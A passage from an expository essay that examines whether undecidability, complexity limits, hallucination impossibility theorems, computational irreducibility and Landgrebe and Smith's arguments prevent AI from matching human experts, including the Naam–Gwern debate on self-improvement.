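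Success in mathematics is much weaker evidence of ability in other fields. Alpöge expects "one dawn across science of something far greater". The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the methods should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including improving AI. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability hardly extends beyond mathematics and programming, so that a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky's prediction depends on tests, and nobody knows how to write one for many things experts do, such as choosing a research question or judging whether a theory explains anything.

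Mathematicians also disagree about the value of the change, though these disputes are not about whether AI systems can find proofs. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) accept that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems", but they fear that a rush to formalise everything would do lasting damage. The Association for Human Mathematics has protested against presenting AI-produced work as progress in the discipline. Other researchers dismissed the protest as an attempt to protect the profession.

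Nobody had a reliable way to predict these results. In March 2026 Tao said the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, and in October he said it needed something beyond current AI, perhaps around 2050. The date was wrong, but his first remark may have been partly right, because the proof links prime numbers to elliptic curves and theta functions in a way that surprised specialists. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, had estimated a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Problem by the end of the year.

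Within about a week of the announcement, the odds on real-money prediction markets that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz calls that an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

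## What hardness results do rule out

No AI system, however capable, will be able to answer every mathematical question correctly. Most of what remains of the sceptical argument after the objections consists of limits like this. Hardness results rule out certain guarantees and limit how much a reasoner gains from more computing power. They count against expert-level AI only if human experts are not subject to the same limits.

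### Err, abstain or run on

Because first-order logic is undecidable, a program that tries to determine whether any given statement is provable must answer incorrectly, decline to answer, or run forever on some statements. A program that searches for a proof for an hour and then declares that none exists will sometimes be wrong. If it reports "I don't know" instead, it makes no mistakes but leaves some provable statements unsettled.

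Engineers can choose which of these failings a system has. A system that outputs only theorems checked by Lean will leave some questions unanswered, but its answers will be right, apart from the small risk of a bug in the checker. Mathematicians show all three failings. Wiles announced a proof with a gap, most number theorists decline to guess about most open problems, and others have been searching for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture since 1742. No human can avoid all three failings, even in principle, unless Lucas and Penrose are right that the mind can do something no computer can.

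Some decidable questions also have no practical method that is guaranteed to answer them. Presburger arithmetic consists of statements about whole numbers that use addition and order but not multiplication, such as "every number is either even or one more than an even number". A program can decide whether any such statement is true. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every program that does this needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of n symbols, for some positive constant c. If c were 0.01, the bound would be four steps for 100 symbols, but about 10³⁰⁸ for 1,000. This result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture, and it applies to a person working by hand as much as to a computer.

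### An examiner who knows the answers in advance

A language model *hallucinates* when it produces a plausible falsehood. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no training method can eliminate hallucination. The paper defines hallucination as any difference between a model's answers and a "ground truth" function, which assigns one correct answer to every question.

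The proof uses diagonalisation. It lists all the states that language models could reach in training as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines the correct answer to s₀ to be different from h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ to be different from h₁'s, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question sₙ instead differs from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hₙ, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

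Another of their theorems has little to do with machines in particular. Suppose a model has learned how 100 films rank against one another and must say which of two new films ranks higher. The proof determines what the model will answer, then defines the ranking so that the answer is wrong. A film critic would do no better against an examiner who could predict the critic's answers and then choose the ranking.

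The theorem therefore proves that for every model there is some truth it can't learn. It doesn't show that any model fails on a truth people care about. The facts of chemistry, for example, don't depend on what a model will say about them. Similarly, the Ingenia theorem proves hardness for some distribution, but not necessarily for the one that matters.

Infinitely many errors can also be too rare to notice, as *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) argues. For example, suppose the probability that a question has n symbols is 2⁻ⁿ, and a model gets every question of up to 100 symbols right and every longer one wrong. The model makes infinitely many errors, but the chance of an error on a randomly drawn question is about 10⁻³⁰.

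Xu and colleagues exempt from their proof models that never answer and systems that get information about the truth from outside, such as from a database or a calculator. The exemption shouldn't cover calculators, because a model with a fixed calculator is still a single program, and one can define a truth that contradicts its answers. The proof doesn't apply to a system that can consult the truth itself, for example by doing an experiment.

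Xu and colleagues also asked models to list all strings of a given length made from the letters a and b. GPT-4 succeeded with strings of six letters but failed with seven. They connect such failures to the length of the list, which has 2ⁿ entries for strings of n letters, too many for any polynomial-time system to write out when n is large. But the list for seven letters has only 128 entries, so a shortage of computing time can't be the reason GPT-4 failed. The theory does apply to strings of 50 letters, which would take a person about 36 million years to list at one string a second.

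### The same number in different words

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, prove a subtler result about simple arithmetic. In their example, a patient must receive a total dose of 1 in the shortest total time from two treatments that deliver a₁ and a₂ per second. If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, the answer is two seconds of the second treatment and none of the first. A question can state 1/2 in many ways, including as a program that prints ever closer approximations to it. A consistent reasoner gives the right answer however the question is worded.

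If each problem comes in only one wording, some AI system gets every problem right. But a system that accepts every wording and always answers must be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has. In a simplified version of the argument, the programs for a₁ and a₂ both keep printing 0.5000, and at some point the system has to stop reading and answer. If it chooses the first treatment, the program for a₂ could be one that runs a copy of the system on this same question and, once the copy answers, settles on a number slightly above 0.5, which makes the second treatment the right choice.

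Such a question has to contain the system's own code. Bastounis and colleagues calculate that, in the programming language MATLAB, the question is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the code. For a network with a trillion weights of two bytes each, that limit is roughly two trillion characters, or hundreds of millions of pages. They note that including only the code for basic arithmetic is enough, but nobody knows how to isolate that part of a large neural network. They also show ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced failing on short questions of a similar type, but the theorem doesn't explain those failures because it is about questions that contain the system's code.

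An AI system might refuse to read questions of that length. Bastounis and colleagues answer that people can handle questions of any length, since someone with a scrollbar can find the last digit of 000…01 however many zeros there are. That is true of finding a last digit, but nobody could work through two trillion characters of program code that simulates their own brain. They summarize the paradox as showing that human-like intelligence brings human-like fallibility, so the paradox does not prevent an AI system from matching human experts.

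They also describe a system that avoids this problem. It reads digits until the two numbers clearly differ, and can then prove which treatment is better. If time runs out first, it answers "I don't know". Such a system is never wrong, and with enough time it solves every case except an exact tie. If a system always answers, no checking program can judge all its answers correctly, and even a checker that uses randomness can't do so with a probability above one half.

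### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, study errors that come from missing information. Their bound applies to *base models*, which have been through only the first stage of training, where a network learns to imitate a large body of text. It is

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements the model might make and |E| the number of false ones. The misclassification rate comes from a test in which half the statements are valid and half are false ones chosen at random, and the model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text at that threshold. If nothing distinguishes valid statements from false ones, the misclassification rate is close to one half and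 the error rate is close to 1.

Birthdays are an example, because no pattern connects a name with a date. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once. A method that goes back to Turing uses the share of items seen only once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. So the model will need a birthday it has never seen about a fifth of the time, and a guess is wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, even if the training text contains no errors.

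A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it imitates the training text badly, so δ is large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. For example, a program that uses a database of answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" when neither applies, never hallucinates.

*Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theory, published by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, defined facts as whatever the source documents contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, so a correct proof of a new theorem would count as a hallucination. The 2025 paper avoids this by counting only falsehoods as errors.

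Later training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so guessing beats abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points, so answering at 80% confidence loses one point on average, while answering at 95% gains half a point.

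Human experts don't know strangers' birthdays either, and students also bluff on exams that don't penalize wrong answers. But base models, unlike people, are limited by training that does little to reward admitting ignorance. Engineers can remove this limit by training the models further and changing the tests.

### What a thousandfold faster machine buys

Hardness results also limit how much a system can gain from more computing power. If a task takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine a thousand times faster can raise n by only about 10, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If it takes n² steps, the same machine can multiply n by about 32, the square root of 1,000. A system that could previously handle n = 100 could then handle about 110 in the first case and about 3,200 in the second.

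| Steps needed | Largest n, 1,000 times the speed | Largest n, a million times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 3,162 | 100,000 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.33ⁿ | 124 | 148 |
| 2ⁿ | 110 | 120 |

A better algorithm can help far more than faster hardware. In 2¹⁰⁰ steps, brute force can handle a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables, while an algorithm that takes 1.33ⁿ steps can handle one with about 243. Brute force would need hardware about 10⁴³ times faster to handle that many variables in the same time. The limits in the table therefore apply only to gains from speed, and a system that finds better methods can gain more. If P ≠ NP, however, no method can make every instance of an NP-hard problem tractable.

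### Naam's argument and Gwern's reply

Science fiction writer Ramez Naam, in his blog essay *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, uses this kind of scaling to argue that AI won't suddenly outpace humanity by designing ever more intelligent successors. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, replied that the question depends on a series of probabilities nobody knows precisely.

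Naam mainly argues that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. In chemistry, exact quantum calculations are infeasible for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximate methods take time proportional to the square of the problem's size. If designing a mind gets harder at that same rate, an AI system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself. The next system would be 19% more intelligent than that one, and so on, with all these gains together adding up to only one further doubling.

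Self-improvement levels off if the effort of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence and each generation has the same time and hardware. For example, if a team of intelligence 1 builds a system of intelligence 2, that system builds one of 2√2, or about 2.83. The next system reaches about 3.36, and the series never passes 4.

But the ceiling also assumes that the amount of hardware stays fixed and that every generation starts from nothing. If hardware doubles with each generation, intelligence eventually does too. If each generation can instead build on its predecessor's design, intelligence keeps rising by about 2 units per generation, without limit. After fifty generations, the system would be about a hundred times as intelligent as the original team, although growth this steady would not be an explosion. A LessWrong post, *the ai explosion might never happen*, describes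 a similar split, in which doublings get ever faster or ever slower depending on whether the returns to software research exceed a threshold. We can't tell from a complexity class which side of that threshold research is on.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern disputes a broader version of the argument, which holds that an AI system could solve only slightly larger problems than people can, so it would gain only slightly greater rewards, with small consequences in the long run. Gwern thinks every step is doubtful or false.

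Some of his objections concern the size of the lead. Hard problems often have good approximate solutions. By 2007, for example, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. People can also change a problem, as when they paint lines on a warehouse floor for a robot that navigates badly. Two reasoners that face the same growth rate can still differ enormously in speed or in how many processors they can buy.

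His other objections concern how much a small lead matters. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, compared with a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Brains probably have diminishing returns too. A human has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat and isn't obviously 113 times as good at anything a cat does, yet humans have transformed the planet. An AI system can also be copied, and a million copies, each no better than one expert, could matter a great deal.

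Gwern is right that the argument needs much more than a complexity class, but he goes too far when he concludes that these classes offer little guidance about what humans or AI systems can do. The fact that sorting takes about n log n steps is good evidence that sorting a long list will be easy, and the lack of any known efficient classical method for simulating quantum systems in general is good evidence that simulating a large molecule exactly will be hard. Results about approximate answers to typical cases are even better evidence. Engineers can also use such results to decide when to stop improving a method and look for another. One of Gwern's own examples supports the use of complexity classes. He mentions quantum computers when discussing constant factors, but their individual operations are much slower than an ordinary computer's, and their advantage in chemistry comes from a better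 growth rate.

Naam and Gwern disagree about how far AI could surpass people, but neither doubts that it could match them. Naam writes that he fully believes human-level machine minds are possible. Experts already manage problems of a certain size, so a machine can equal them without solving larger problems that are exponentially harder.

### Processes without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that for many systems, no calculation can predict the result faster than following the process step by step. He calls this *computational irreducibility*, and in a 2024 essay he argued that it will stop AI from ever completely "solving" science.

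His favourite examples are rows of black and white cells that change by a fixed rule. In Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. If the first row has a single black cell, a shortcut can replace step-by-step simulation. After 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps, for example, exactly two cells are black, each 1,048,576 places from the start. In Rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's previous colour if the cell and its right neighbour were both white, and the opposite colour otherwise. The middle column of the resulting pattern looks random, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut for it. Finding the middle cell after a million steps by direct simulation takes about 10¹² updates.

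Nobody has proved that Rule 30 has no shortcut, and in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling a version of the question. But the time hierarchy theorem, which Sikka and Sikka used in their argument against language models, does imply that no method can greatly speed up every computation.

Irreducibility limits human scientists in the same way. They make progress where shortcuts exist, in what Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without computing every second in between, and engineers can calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. AlphaFold predicts the final shape of many proteins without simulating how they fold. Wolfram accepts that AI can help find and use such pockets. His principle implies that some predictions will always require a long simulation, but it gives no reason to expect people to find shortcuts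 that machines miss.

### Landgrebe and Smith on modelling minds

A limit that applied only to machines would be a more serious problem. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith claim to have found one in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that a machine with human-level intelligence would need software that emulates the human "neurocognitive system", which would require a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. They say the brain is a complex system, and nobody can model complex systems accurately enough. They compare trying to build such a machine to trying to build a perpetual motion machine.

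In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse the claim that no known mathematics can model such systems with the claim that no possible mathematics could. Their conclusion needs the second claim, but their evidence supports only the first. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the necessary revolution in mathematics would have to go beyond the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled it out. Rapaport points out that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about calculus. A proof of impossibility, like the one for the halting problem, would derive a contradiction from the assumption that a model exists, and Landgrebe and Smith's book contains no such proof.

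Landgrebe and Smith come closest to a general argument when they write that even an approximate model must fail, because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport reads this as suggesting that the problem is in NP, but it sounds more like chaos, in which small errors grow quickly. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days. This limits how well we can predict what a particular brain will do next month, but an intelligent machine doesn't have to make such predictions. Just as a simulated storm can diverge from the real one and still be realistic, a simulated mathematician can have different ideas from the original and still prove theorems.

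Rapaport also rejects the premise that emulating a brain is the only route to intelligence. A program can use other means to do what a person does, and it only has to fall somewhere within the wide range of human-level intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith's claims about language are easier to test than their claims about brains. They held that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject. They still make mistakes, but people would also fail a standard that allowed none.

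Landgrebe and Smith could instead appeal to the complexity of the world in which any intelligent machine has to act. They say that inexact predictions aren't good enough for a machine that replaces people in complex tasks. But people act in the same world with incomplete models of it, and Rapaport argues that they have to, because anyone who tried to take everything into account would never act. For that complexity to limit only machines, Landgrebe and Smith would have to explain why rough models are good enough for a brain but not for a computer.
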